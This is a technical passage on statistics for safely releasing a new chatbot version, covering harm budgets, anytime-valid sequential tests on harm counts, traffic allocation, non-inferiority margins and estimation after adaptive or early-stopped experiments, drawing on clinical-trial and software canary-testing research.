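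next stage = the smaller of what the budget allows and what the precision target still requires.

At a 10% share, the running example needs about 181,000 conversations on the new version. After the first 100,000, the target requires 81,000 more. If there have been nine harms, the budget would allow 251,000 more, so the target sets the limit and 170,000 conversations are not exposed to the new version unnecessarily. If there have been 18 harms, the budget allows only 20,000 more, and the developer has to accept a less precise answer or find a larger budget.

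Uber's framework also loses some precision through its choice of comparison group. At each stage, it analyses only as many people on the old version as on the new one. This keeps the two groups balanced from day to day, so a bad day late in the release, when the new version has more traffic, does not make that version look worse. But when the new version has 1% of traffic, comparing it with another 1% instead of the remaining 99% makes the standard error in the running example about 22% larger, even though using the extra baseline conversations would expose nobody else to the new version.

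The optimal traffic split changes when the developer is choosing among several new versions under one budget. Si, Blanchet and colleagues (2022), in *A/B Tests Under a Safety Budget*, study experiments that end when the accumulated loss reaches a limit, and look for the fixed split least likely to pick the wrong version. When all versions' outcomes have the same variance, the best version should get at least as much traffic as it would without a budget, because giving more traffic to worse versions would use up the budget before the experiment had collected enough data. But the developer does not know in advance which version is best, so it would have to estimate this split from the same limited data.

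## Stopping early when the new version looks more harmful

A harm budget slows a release but doesn't show when the evidence is strong enough to withdraw the new version. Waiting for the planned end of the experiment lets more users come to harm, so the developer needs a test it can check after every harm.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

A 5% false-alarm rate normally applies to a single check. Suppose the two versions are equally harmful and the developer checks halfway through the experiment and again at the end, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. The second check includes the data from the first, so the results often agree, but the chance of at least one false alarm is still about 8%. Each extra check raises that chance. The developer also stops at the first alarm, so later data cannot correct it.

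Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a trial with yes/no outcomes and 20 checks. Rules with a nominal false-alarm rate of 2.5% gave false alarms 13% to 15% of the time. One of these was a Bayesian rule that stops when the treatment has a 97.5% probability of being better. Reducing its false-alarm rate to 2.5% required raising that threshold to about 99.8%.

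Checking after every observation makes false alarms even more likely. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) ran two ordinary tests at the 5% level on 100 simulated experiments with no real difference, checking after each new pair of observations up to 5,000 pairs. The tests gave false alarms in 64 and 57 of the experiments, while a test designed for continuous checking gave none. The researchers had seen Netflix developers repeatedly apply tests meant to be used only once.

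### A test that counts only harms

An anytime-valid test for rare harms needs only a record of which version caused each harm. If the versions are equally harmful, the next harm comes from the new version with probability s, its share of traffic. If the new version is r times as harmful, the new and old versions produce harms in the ratio sr to 1 − s, so this probability rises to sr/(sr + 1 − s).

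The developer starts with an evidence score of 1. After each harm, it multiplies the score by how much more likely that harm's source is under a ratio of r than under no difference:

- after a harm by the new version, multiply by r/(sr + 1 − s)
- after a harm by the baseline, multiply by 1/(sr + 1 − s).

Harmless conversations leave the score unchanged. With a balanced split and r = 2, each harm from the new version multiplies the score by 4/3, and each harm from the old version multiplies it by 2/3. If 22 of the first 30 harms come from the new version, the score is (4/3)²² × (2/3)⁸, or about 22. The developer stops the experiment when the score reaches 20.

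The threshold of 20 guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, however often the developer checks. If the versions are equally harmful, the average factor is

s × r/(sr + 1 − s) + (1 − s) × 1/(sr + 1 − s) = 1,

so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 and quits on reaching 20. If this happened more than 5% of the time, the gambler would make a profit on average, which a fair game doesn't allow. This result is known as Ville's inequality, after a 1939 work by Jean Ville. The guarantee also holds if the new version is safer than the baseline, because the average factor is then below 1.

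Statisticians call such a score an e-process. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) develops the version for counts of events in online experiments. *The Safe Logrank Test* (ter Schure, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) uses the same factors for medical trials that measure how long patients go without an event such as an illness.

### Why the traffic share can change

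The average factor is 1 for every value of s, so the developer can change the traffic share during the experiment, even in response to earlier harms. It must set the share before assigning each conversation and use that same share to score any harm in that conversation. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (Turner, Ly and Grünwald, 2021) gives an equivalent condition for data that arrive in blocks, in which the sizes of the two groups may depend on past data but the experimenter must fix them before the block begins. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), which describes a test used on a commercial A/B testing platform, also proves false-alarm control under an arbitrary allocation rule.

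This is a big advantage over the Wald test, which can give false alarms very often when the traffic split depends on the data. The harm-count test doesn't estimate a variance, so a run of harmless conversations can't distort its result.

If users stay on one version, s should be the new version's share of the users who could suffer the next harm. In ter Schure and colleagues' method, the analyst recalculates this share before each event and removes patients from the calculation after their first event. A chatbot developer could count only each user's first harm, so that a few at-risk users with many harmful conversations can't trigger the alarm.

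The test has other conditions that a live service could violate:

- **Changes over time must affect both versions equally.** The harm rates themselves may drift. In a sign-up experiment that Lindon and Malek analysed, the data contradicted the assumption of constant success rates but were consistent with a constant ratio between the two versions. Using the ratio, the company could have picked a winner in about one week instead of nine.
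- **The traffic share must be correct.** A bug in the assignment software could look like a difference in harm. Lindon and Malek use the same kind of test to compare the number of users in each group with the intended shares.
- **Verdicts must arrive equally fast.** If reviewers confirm the new version's harms sooner, the running count will contain too many of them.
- **The judge must treat both versions alike.** Otherwise the test may detect a difference in the judge's errors.

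Even a judge with equal error rates can make an increase in harm hard to detect. With the earlier classifier, a doubling of harm raises the flag rate by only 8%. A score designed for a ratio of 2 would shrink on average, because the flags fit "no difference" better than a doubling. A score designed for a ratio of 1.08 would need about 3,800 flags from 3.4 million conversations. Reviewers should therefore confirm flags before the developer counts them as harms.

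### How long the test takes

The score grows by multiplication, so its logarithm grows by addition. In the running example, two thirds of harms come from the new version under a balanced split, and each harm adds on average

(2/3) × ln(4/3) + (1/3) × ln(2/3) = 0.0566.

Reaching 20 means reaching ln 20 = 3.00 on the log scale, which takes about 53 harms. The two versions together cause 15 harms per 100,000 conversations, so the test stops after about 353,000 conversations. The table repeats the calculation for other shares and gives times for a service that handles ten million conversations a day.

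| Share to the new version | Harms before stopping | Total conversations | Conversations on the new version | Expected excess harms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58.6% (Neyman allocation) | 59 | 370,000 | 217,000 | 22 | 53 minutes |
| 50% | 53 | 353,000 | 176,000 | 18 | 51 minutes |
| 10% | 98 | 887,000 | 89,000 | 9 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 793 | 7.9 million | 79,000 | 8 | 19 hours |

These figures should be about 5% higher with a balanced split and 8% higher with a 1% share, because the last harm usually takes the score past 20. The stopping time also varies widely. With a balanced split, roughly one experiment in ten needs more than 100 harms to stop.

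Giving the new version a small share of traffic reduces the number of people exposed to it before the alarm. A harm by the new version nearly doubles the score at a 1% share, because few harms would come from that version by chance, but raises it by only a third with a balanced split. As in the fixed-length experiment, though, going below 10% gains little. Compared with a 10% share, a 1% share prevents about one more excess harm and delays the alarm by 17 hours.

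The fixed-length balanced experiment needed 514,000 conversations for a 90% chance of detecting the doubling. The sequential test usually finishes sooner, but if the developer ended it at 514,000 conversations, it would have detected the doubling only about 80% of the time. Sokolova and Sokolov found a similar loss of power in their simulated trial. With 20 evenly spaced checks, their anytime-valid test had 72.3% power, compared with 86.1% for a group sequential design, which sets stricter thresholds for a schedule of checks chosen in advance. The anytime-valid test had more power when they monitored the data continuously, as a chatbot developer would want to.

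### The split that detects harm soonest

For a given ratio, one traffic share makes the score grow fastest per conversation. Multiplying the average growth per harm by the number of harms per conversation gives

growth = p0 × [sr ln r − (sr + 1 − s) ln(sr + 1 − s)].

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

s = (r^(r/(r − 1))/e − 1)/(r − 1).

At r = 2, this is (4/e − 1)/1, or about 47%. The next table compares it with the Neyman allocation.

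| Rate ratio r | Fastest share | Neyman share | Conversations at the fastest share | Conversations with a balanced split | Conversations at the Neyman share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 59% | 352,000 | 353,000 | 370,000 |
| 4 | 45% | 67% | 61,000 | 62,000 | 75,000 |
| 10 | 42% | 76% | 13,700 | 14,000 | 22,100 |

Early stopping favours a different traffic split from minimum variance. As the new version's share of traffic rises, it causes more harms, but each one is weaker evidence that it is more harmful. If it handles 76% of traffic, most harms should come from it even when the versions are equally harmful. At a very low share, each of its harms is strong evidence, but few occur. The share that allows the fastest stop balances these two effects and is always a little below half when the new version is more harmful.

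Azriel and colleagues found that a nearly even split is also usually best for power in experiments of fixed length. An adaptive rule has almost nothing to gain with early stopping either, because an even split takes only 0.3% longer than the fastest one at r = 2 and 2.6% longer at r = 10. Adapting could help more when a developer tests several new versions at once and wants to know whether any of them is harmful. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan, 2026) presents an algorithm for such problems that learns which data source produces evidence fastest and samples mostly from that one. As the required false-alarm rate approaches zero, the algorithm's average stopping time approaches the best possible. In a harm experiment, though, it would send more users to whichever version looked most dangerous.

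A developer can also change the share to protect users. Suppose the developer starts with a balanced split and cuts the new version's share to 10% when the score reaches 5. If the new version has doubled the harm rate, the cut reduces the expected excess harms before the alarm at a score of 20 from about 18 to 14, but delays the alarm from about 51 minutes to 86. At most 20% of new versions that are only as harmful as the old one would ever trigger the cut. *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials* (Kanrar, Li and colleagues, 2025) similarly combines continuous monitoring with a rule that considers safety when choosing each patient's dose. Its intervals rely on large-sample approximations and continuous outcomes, so they are less suitable for rare harms.

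### When the ratio is unknown

The developer has to choose r before knowing how harmful the new version is. A wrong choice doesn't increase false alarms, but it can delay or prevent detection. With a balanced split, a score designed for a ratio of 2 grows on average only if the true ratio is above about 1.4.

Ter Schure and colleagues recommend setting r to the smallest increase that matters. If the true ratio is larger, the score grows faster than planned, though not as fast as a score designed for the true ratio. Another option is to calculate scores for several values of r and average them. An average of fair games is still a fair game, so the threshold stays at 20.

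Lindon and Malek average over all possible ratios, using a Dirichlet distribution to weight them. With two versions, a balanced split and equal weight on every possible share of harms, the score after a harms by the new version and b by the baseline is

2^(a+b) × a! × b!/(a + b + 1)!.

For 22 harms against 8, this gives 5.9, while the score designed for a ratio of 2 gives 22. The table shows roughly how many harms each method needs with a balanced split.

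| Score | True ratio 1.5 | True ratio 2 | True ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for r = 2 | 287 | 53 | 13 |
| Designed for r = 10 | Usually no alarm | Usually no alarm | 8 |
| Average of these two | 354 | 65 | 9 |
| Lindon and Malek's average, equal weights | 250 | 80 | 10 |

The average of two scores is a good compromise for harm monitoring. It takes about a quarter longer to detect a doubling than the first score, which is designed for that case, but is nearly as fast as the second when the new version is ten times as harmful. If the first six harms all come from the new version, the average reaches 21 and the experiment stops. The first score would be only 5.6 at that point, and would stop the experiment only after 11 such harms in a row.

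Lindon and Malek's method gives weight to decreases in harm as well as increases, so it can also detect when the new version is safer. That is useful for a general comparison, but it delays a warning when the increase in harm is moderate.

Researchers stopped SWEPIS, a trial of when to induce labour, early because of harm. They based the decision on an ordinary p-value, which was no longer valid once they departed from the planned sample size. Turner and colleagues applied their own test to the trial and found that it would have justified stopping after the same number of events.

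### Canary tests in software

Software companies already use tests like these to catch faulty updates. In a canary test, a company gives an update to a small random group of users while a control group keeps the existing software, and withdraws the update if it performs worse.

Lindon and Malek describe a canary test at a large streaming company that counted successful video starts. A bug in the new software affected about 60% of devices. The test detected the bug in less than a second, and the company cancelled the release.

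Lindon and colleagues report two more cases at Netflix. In one, the test took about 65 seconds to detect that a change to the app made videos start more slowly. The median delay had risen by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In the other, the test took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device. Lindon and colleagues estimate that Netflix's earlier method, based on tests meant to be used only once, would have taken 30 minutes or more. All three cases are bugs that the tests caught, so they show how quickly the tests can detect a fault but not how often they miss one.

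Detection is fast because a streaming service records a huge number of events. In the running example, the large chatbot service would record about one harm a minute across both versions, so reaching 53 harms would take 51 minutes. A service with 100,000 conversations a day would need three and a half days.

The two papers also test different things. The Netflix cases compare the whole distribution of delays, or of the times between events. The method for counts assumes that the pattern of events stays stable during the test, which is reasonable for a test that lasts seconds. Rare chatbot harms arrive slowly, and for such events Lindon and colleagues suggest the count test of Lindon and Malek, which allows for changes over time.

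### Choosing the threshold

Lowering the threshold gives an earlier warning but allows more false alarms. The table shows this trade-off for a balanced traffic split and a doubled harm rate.

| Threshold | Maximum false-alarm rate | Conversations before stopping | Expected excess harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 189,000 | 9 |
| 10 | 10% | 271,000 | 14 |
| 20 | 5% | 353,000 | 18 |
| 100 | 1% | 542,000 | 27 |

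A developer can choose between these by putting both kinds of error on the same scale. Suppose a fraction g of new versions double the harm rate and the rest change nothing, and a false alarm costs as much as F excess harms. Each unit of ln A, where A is the threshold, adds about 5.9 excess harms when the new version is harmful. The expected cost is then at most

(1 − g)F/A + 5.9 × g × ln A,

which is lowest at A = (1 − g)F/(5.9g). If one new version in ten doubles the harm rate, a threshold of 20 is right when a false alarm costs as much as 13 excess harms. If a false alarm means only a short pause for review and costs as much as three, the best threshold is about 5.

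A related rule in *Early Stopping in Contextual Bandits and Inferences* (Cui, 2025) ends an experiment when another batch of data would reduce the expected loss from a wrong choice by less than the batch costs to collect. The rule suits a developer who cares mainly about the total cost, but it doesn't set a limit on false alarms.

The worst error is releasing a harmful version because the experiment ended without an alarm. At ten million conversations a day, the version in the running example would cause 1,000 excess harms daily after release, far more than any experiment in the table causes. Lowering the threshold only partly reduces this risk. The developer can reduce it further by requiring positive evidence of safety before release and by continuing the test afterwards, with a small group of users still on the baseline.

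Tracking several harms at once requires a higher threshold. With 20 categories of harm and a threshold of 20 for each, a new version as harmful as the old one would cause up to one false alarm per experiment on average. A threshold of 400 for each category keeps the overall false-alarm rate below 5%. Since ln 400 is twice ln 20, detecting a doubling of the harm rate in any one category takes about 106 harms in that category instead of 53.

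A fixed deadline also changes which score is best. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) derives a score by working backwards from the test the experimenter would use at the deadline. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the score at any moment is 20 times the chance that the final count will cross the cutoff, assuming the versions do not differ. If the developer sets the deadline at 77 harms, about the number in the fixed balanced experiment, this score would detect a doubling about 88% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for the multiplying score. But it reaches 20 only when the final result is certain, usually around the 70th harm, so it gives a later warning than the multiplying score.

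*Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (2026) describes a score designed to minimise the expected number of participants, which is closer to the aim of a safety monitor. It does this by adding a penalty for each participant recruited before the score reaches its threshold. The method is for single-group trials with yes/no outcomes, but a sequence of harms has the same form, since each harm either comes from the new version or doesn't.

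### Stopping after a single severe harm

Some harms, such as an AI agent destroying a customer's records, are so serious that a developer will want to stop after one. With a balanced split, a single harm is weak statistical evidence. Whatever ratio the developer designs the score for, one harm by the new version can multiply the score by at most 1/s, where s is the new version's share of traffic, so a balanced split allows it to double at most. One harm can raise the score from 1 to 20 only if the new version's share is below 5%, because otherwise the harm would come from the new version at least 5% of the time even if both versions were equally harmful. With a 1% share and a score designed for a ratio of 100, the first harm by the new version would multiply the score by about 50.

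Stopping after one severe harm is therefore usually a precaution, and its false alarm rate depends on how often the baseline causes the same kind of harm. Suppose the new version handles 200,000 conversations and is no more harmful than the baseline. If the baseline causes such a harm once in 100,000 conversations, the rule would stop the experiment 86% of the time. If the baseline causes one in ten million, the rule would stop it 2% of the time. A developer should reserve this rule for harms that the baseline almost never causes.

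Pausing the experiment gives the developer time to run the same conversation through the baseline many times and see whether the baseline would have caused the harm too. If so, the developer can resume the experiment with its score intact, since the test allows pauses.

### Showing that the new version is no worse

The score may stay below 20 because the experiment was too short, so failing to reach 20 is not evidence that the new version is safe. If the versions are equally harmful, at least 95% of experiments would run forever under this rule alone. The developer therefore needs a second rule for deciding that the new version is safe enough.

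No finite experiment can show that two harm rates are exactly equal, so the developer has to choose a margin, the smallest ratio it wants to rule out. Trial statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. It reverses the roles of the two hypotheses. The developer starts by assuming that the new version is at least r times as harmful and collects evidence that the versions are equal. The factors are the earlier ones turned upside down:

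- after a harm by the new version, multiply by (sr + 1 − s)/r
- after a harm by the baseline, multiply by sr + 1 − s.

The new score is 1 divided by the old one, so a developer using the same r for both tests needs to track only one number. If the original score reaches 20, the new version looks more harmful. If it falls to 1/20, the developer can conclude that the harm rate has not doubled, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong. This is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Sokolova and Sokolov recommend using a reciprocal score to stop trials of treatments that are unlikely to be useful.

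With both limits, the test in the running example takes on average about 320,000 conversations if the harm rate has doubled and 460,000 if it hasn't changed. A fixed-length experiment with the same two 5% error rates needs about 649,000. The sequential test loses most of this advantage when the true ratio is about 1.4, because the score then has no tendency to rise or fall. It may also stop and rule out a doubling even though the new version is 40% more harmful.

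Ruling out smaller increases takes much longer. The next table assumes that the versions are equally harmful and the split is balanced.

| Ratio to rule out | Harms needed | Conversations | Time at ten million a day | Excess harms a day if the true ratio is at the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51 | 509,000 | 1.2 hours | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 147 | 1.5 million | 3.5 hours | 500 |
| 1.2 | 722 | 7.2 million | 17 hours | 200 |
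| 1.1 | 2,600 | 26 million | 2.6 days | 100 |

The last column shows how much harm a developer might accept by choosing each margin. The large service has little reason to accept a wide margin, because even 2.6 days is short compared with months of use. A service with 100,000 conversations a day would need about nine months to rule out a 10% increase, and would probably have to settle for a margin of 1.5, which takes two weeks.

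A developer can also calculate a range of plausible ratios that stays valid at every check, and accept the new version when the top of the range falls below the margin. Sokolova and Sokolov find this easier to explain to the committees that oversee trials. The best single estimate at stopping needs more care, because it tends to exaggerate the harm when an alarm ended the experiment.

Lindon and colleagues have a similar rule for software, which accepts an update once their limits on the difference between versions fall within a chosen tolerance. These limits hold for any kind of outcome, so they don't benefit from the low variance of rare events. If a developer applied them directly to harm verdicts with a tolerance of 10 per 100,000, even the form meant for a single check could need 3.5 billion conversations on each model version. The harm-count test can rule out an increase of that size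 with about half a million conversations in total.

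## Estimating the difference from adaptive and stopped data

When the experiment ends, the developer needs an estimate of how much more harm the new version does, and a range for the error in that estimate. Dividing each version's harms by its conversations can give a misleading estimate if the traffic share changed during the experiment or if the results determined when it stopped.

### Weighting for a changing traffic share

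Suppose a service handles a million conversations on each of two days. On the first day, a distressing news story brings in many vulnerable users, and both versions cause harm four times as often as on the second. Over the two days, the average rates are still 10 per 100,000 conversations for the baseline and 20 for the new version. The developer gives the new version 5% of traffic on the first day and 50% on the second. The table shows the expected counts.

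| | New version's conversations | New version's harms | Baseline's conversations | Baseline's harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 50,000 | 16 | 950,000 | 152 |
| Second day | 500,000 | 40 | 500,000 | 20 |
| Both days | 550,000 | 56 | 1,450,000 | 172 |

The raw rates are 10.2 per 100,000 for the new version and 11.9 for the baseline. The new version has twice the baseline's harm rate on both days but looks slightly safer, because 91% of its conversations come from the quiet day, compared with 34% of the baseline's.

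The inverse-probability-weighted estimator corrects this. On the first day the new version handled one conversation in 20, so dividing by that probability makes each of its harms stand for the 20 it would have caused with all the traffic. The corrected rates are

- new version: (16/0.05 + 40/0.5)/2,000,000 = 20 per 100,000
- baseline: (152/0.95 + 20/0.5)/2,000,000 = 10 per 100,000.

Raw rates can also mislead when users don't change, if the allocation rule reacts to results. Suppose the new version's true harm rate is 20 per 100,000 conversations, and its first batch is 5,000 conversations. It then gets another 5,000 if the first batch contained no harm, and another 50,000 otherwise. Its raw rate will average only about 17 per 100,000, because a first batch with no harm is followed by too little new data to correct the low estimate. Dai and colleagues proved that the weighted estimator doesn't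 have this bias, as long as each version always has some chance of receiving the next conversation.

The software has to log the probability used for every assignment, after any clipping or cap. If the developer kept only the average share, 27.5% in the two-day example, weighting would reproduce the misleading raw rates. If users stay on one version, the right probability is the one from the day they joined. If a user joined the new version at a 5% share and has a harmful conversation on the second day, that conversation still counts 20 times rather than twice.

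Small shares produce large weights, which make the estimate noisy. In the two-day example, the standard error of the difference is 4.1 per 100,000, compared with 1.7 if the split had been even on both days. About 94% of the variance comes from the new version's 16 expected harms on the first day. One harm more or fewer that day changes the new version's estimated rate by 1 per 100,000.

### Intervals for adaptive experiments

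An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which assumes that the estimate's error follows a normal distribution. This assumption needs a new proof under an adaptive rule, because each assignment depends on earlier results. Dai and colleagues conjecture that the assumption holds for Clip-OGD, and their simulations support this, but they advise caution until someone proves it.

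They did prove that, for large experiments, a wider interval based on Chebyshev's inequality is valid. The inequality holds for any distribution with a finite variance, so the interval must be wide enough for the worst one. At 95% confidence, it extends 1/√0.05, or 4.47, standard errors either side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 for a normal interval. Matching the normal interval's width therefore takes about 5.2 times as many conversations.

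Chen and colleagues have since proved a central limit theorem for Sigmoid-FTRL, which justifies the multiplier of 1.96 in large experiments even if outcomes drift. In the running example, no allocation rule can save more than 3% of the conversations, so a proof that the narrower interval is valid matters far more than small differences in the rules' precision. A fixed share also allows the narrower interval, without any new theory.

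*Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) uses predictions of each outcome to make such intervals less conservative. Rare harms are hard to predict, so the gain here would probably be small.

These intervals are valid for a single analysis. A developer who keeps checking needs a confidence sequence, which *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) defines as a series of intervals, one after each observation, that all contain the true value with the stated probability. Liang and Bojinov (2023), in *An Experimental Design for Anytime-Valid Causal Inference on Multi-Armed Bandits*, give one with half-width

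(1/t) × √(2(S + 1/η²) × ln(√(Sη² + 1)/α)).

Here t is the number of conversations so far, α is the permitted error rate, and S is the sum of the harms, each divided by the square of its assignment probability. The constant η determines when the interval is narrowest relative to the standard error.

The table compares the three intervals for a balanced experiment with a million conversations, where S is about 600.

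| 95% interval | Multiplier of the standard error | Half-width, per 100,000 | Conversations needed to match the normal interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.96 | 4.8 | 1 million |
| Confidence sequence, with η tuned to S = 600 | 3.03 | 7.4 | 2.4 million |
| Chebyshev-type | 4.47 | 11.0 | 5.2 million |

The Chebyshev-type interval cannot distinguish the true difference of 10 from zero, but the confidence sequence usually can if η is chosen sensibly. Liang and Bojinov set η from the planned number of subjects, which suits their simulations because the outcomes there are common. With a million conversations and rare harms, this choice gives a half-width of 87 per 100,000, so the developer should base η on the expected value of S instead.

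All three intervals rely on large-sample approximations, but the harm-count test gives an exact confidence sequence for the rate ratio. The sequence contains every ratio the test has not yet rejected. With a balanced split, and 22 harms from one version and 8 from the other, Lindon and Malek's equally weighted score gives a range from 0.85 to 11. If the experimenters had planned from the start to analyse exactly 30 harms, they could report a narrower range, from 1.2 to 7.1.

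### The Mixture Adaptive Design

A bandit algorithm that nearly stops using one version makes the weights on that version's harms grow without limit. Liang and Bojinov's Mixture Adaptive Design prevents this by assigning some conversations by coin toss, whatever the algorithm prefers. The new version's share is

δ/2 + (1 − δ) × the share chosen by the algorithm,

where δ is the fraction assigned by coin toss. It may shrink during the experiment, but more slowly than 1/t^(1/4). Liang and Bojinov prove that their confidence sequence is then valid in large samples and closes in on the true average difference. They also assume that outcomes are bounded and that the total variance grows at least in proportion to the number of subjects. Earlier confidence sequences needed a fixed minimum share for each version, which standard bandit algorithms do not respect.

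The drawback of coin tosses is that they keep sending users to the worse version. Suppose the algorithm would already choose the baseline for every conversation, so that users get the new version only through coin tosses. The table shows the result for a million conversations in the running example.

| Fraction assigned by coin toss (δ) | Conversations on the new version | Expected excess harms | Standard error, per 100,000 |
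|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500,000 | 50 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 100,000 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 1/t^0.24, shrinking to 3.6% | 24,000 | 2 | 9.5 |

A fixed 10% share would give the same results as the middle row. A real algorithm would do worse, since it can identify the more harmful version only after dozens of harms have occurred. The algorithm could help if the new version turned out to be safer, because it would then move traffic towards that version.

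Liang and Bojinov simulated 10,000 subjects with yes/no outcomes that occurred 20% to 80% of the time. When the treatments differed, a standard bandit's intervals missed the true difference too often, and many never excluded zero. The mixture design's intervals were as accurate as promised, and its reward was only slightly lower than the bandit's. Harvard D^3's *Smarter Business Decisions with Mixture Adaptive Design (MAD)* recommends the design to managers for phasing out weak options quickly. But 10,000 conversations in the running example would contain only 1.5 harms on average, so both the algorithm and the interval would rely on very few harms.

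Mixing could be more useful with ClipSMT, because it would prevent the rule from sending too little traffic to the baseline, much as a cap does. With δ at 20%, the baseline would always get at least 10% of traffic.

### Normal intervals with only tens of harms

A common rule of thumb, which *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) traces to textbooks, is that a normal interval is acceptable once the expected number of events reaches 5 or 10. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, Bai and Lam (2023) checked how often 95% intervals contain the true rate of a one-in-a-million event.

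| Expected number of events | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.0% | 96.3% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 92.6% | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| 30 | 93.1% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 94.6% | 95.5% |

The Wilson interval also uses a normal approximation, but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. The exact interval uses the binomial distribution. Bai and Lam recommend the exact interval when the developer needs a guarantee and the Wilson interval otherwise.

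The normal interval is also more likely to fall below the true rate than above it. If the new version gets 5% of a million conversations, it is expected to produce ten harms. With ten expected harms, the interval lies entirely below the true rate 6.7% of the time and entirely above it 0.7% of the time. When fewer harms occur by chance, the estimated rate and its standard error both fall, so the interval is low and narrow. Most of the errors therefore make a harmful version look safer than it is.

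Weighting further reduces the effective number of harms, which is approximately the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. In the two-day example, the new version's 56 harms are equivalent to only about 24 equally weighted ones. The developer should use that smaller number to judge whether a normal interval is safe.

Bai and Lam also tested sampling until a fixed number of events has occurred. Under this rule, normal intervals contained the true rate 95% to 96% of the time, even with five events. This result does not apply to an experiment that stops because one version looks worse.

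### Why experiments stopped for harm overstate it

Suppose the developer plans a balanced experiment of 514,000 conversations and checks it once, halfway through, stopping if the estimated difference exceeds 12 per 100,000. The true difference is 10, and the standard error at the check is 4.8. About a third of such experiments stop early, and their estimates average 15.2, because only those with high estimates stop. The rest run to the end and average 8.7, because their first-half estimates tend to be low. The average over all experiments is 10.9.

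The overstatement among experiments that stop early is called conditional bias, and the much smaller error across all experiments is called unconditional bias. Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues (2022) explain in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* that conditional bias tends to be larger when a trial stops earlier. For a release decision, understating the difference may be more dangerous, because a harmful version that passes the check looks safer than it is.

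With the harm-count test, the time of the alarm almost completely determines the estimated ratio. In a balanced experiment with a score designed for a doubling, the estimates look like this:

| Harms at the alarm | New version's harms | Baseline's harms | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 19 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 54 | 36 | 18 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 63 | 37 | 1.7 |

All three results can occur when the true ratio is 2. About six in ten alarms come before the 54th harm, so the estimates made at those alarms overstate the ratio.

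Statisticians disagree about how much correction an early stop needs. Asikanius, Wolbers and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features*, report no consensus on the best method and say that most trials publish uncorrected estimates. They cite Freidlin and Korn, who conclude that stopping has a negligible effect on estimates once a well-designed trial has at least half its planned information. This doesn't contradict the average of 15.2 in the example, because Freidlin and Korn compare stopped trials with fixed-length trials that had similarly positive results, and those trials also overstate the effect.

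One remedy is a median-unbiased estimate, which is equally likely to be too high or too low across all the ways the experiment could have gone. The analyst calculates it by ranking possible results by when the experiment stopped and then by the strength of the evidence, so the developer has to specify the stopping rule in advance. Estimates that correct for conditional bias are more variable, and Asikanius and colleagues note that they can have the opposite sign from the uncorrected estimate. A developer could then withdraw a version for harm and report an estimate that it was safer than the baseline.

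Robertson and colleagues advise choosing the estimator before the trial, preferably one with little or no bias if available. A developer can report that estimate with a confidence sequence, which remains valid if the trial stops early.

Verdicts that arrive after the alarm offer another check, because they did not affect the decision to stop. If reviews take half an hour at the large service, about 208,000 conversations are still awaiting verdicts when the alarm sounds. Those verdicts alone give an unbiased estimate of the difference, with a standard error of about 5.4 per 100,000, as long as review times do not depend on the verdict.

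Early stopping also affects the evidence on other harms. Robertson and colleagues describe a trial of vitamin E for premature babies that stopped early because it seemed to reduce bleeding in the skull. A later review found that vitamin E raised the risk of sepsis, which the trial had missed. A chatbot experiment that stops early because of one category of harm may also provide little information about the others, and its estimates for related categories will tend to be exaggerated too.

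### Late and missing verdicts

If reviewers have confirmed 90% of the new version's harms but only 60% of the baseline's, the new version will appear 1.5 times as harmful even when the two are equally harmful. The simplest fix is to compare only conversations old enough for all their verdicts to have arrived, though this delays any warning.

Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, keep the recent data by estimating a narrower quantity, the difference between how many events would have appeared by now if everyone had been on the new version and how many if everyone had been on the old one. A user with no event so far counts as zero. They prove that the error in the estimated difference is not generally a martingale (a process whose expected next change is always zero), as the usual proofs require,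 because the version can affect how soon an event appears. The error for each version separately is a martingale, so they calculate a 97.5% confidence sequence for each and combine them. In 99% of 200 simulated repetitions, the combined intervals contained the true difference from start to finish, against a target of 95%.

In one test of new software, some devices ran out of memory and crashed, sometimes only after hours of use. The method detected the increase in crashes almost immediately. However, it assumes that subjects are assigned independently, with no adaptation to earlier results, so its guarantee does not cover adaptive allocation.

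Delays are less of a problem for the traffic split. *Group Efficient Randomized-Adaptive Designs with Delayed and Missing Responses* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proves that a rule updated after each group of patients still approaches its target share if delays are not too long and whether a result is missing is unrelated to the outcome. If a fraction β of results is missing, the variance of the realised share grows by a factor of 1/(1 − β). In the pain-relief trial used as a test case, 24% of results were missing, which gives a factor of about 1.3. *Efficient Response-Adaptive Randomization for Multi-arm Trials with Prioritized Composite Endpoints* (2026) proves a similar result for delays in trials with several treatments.

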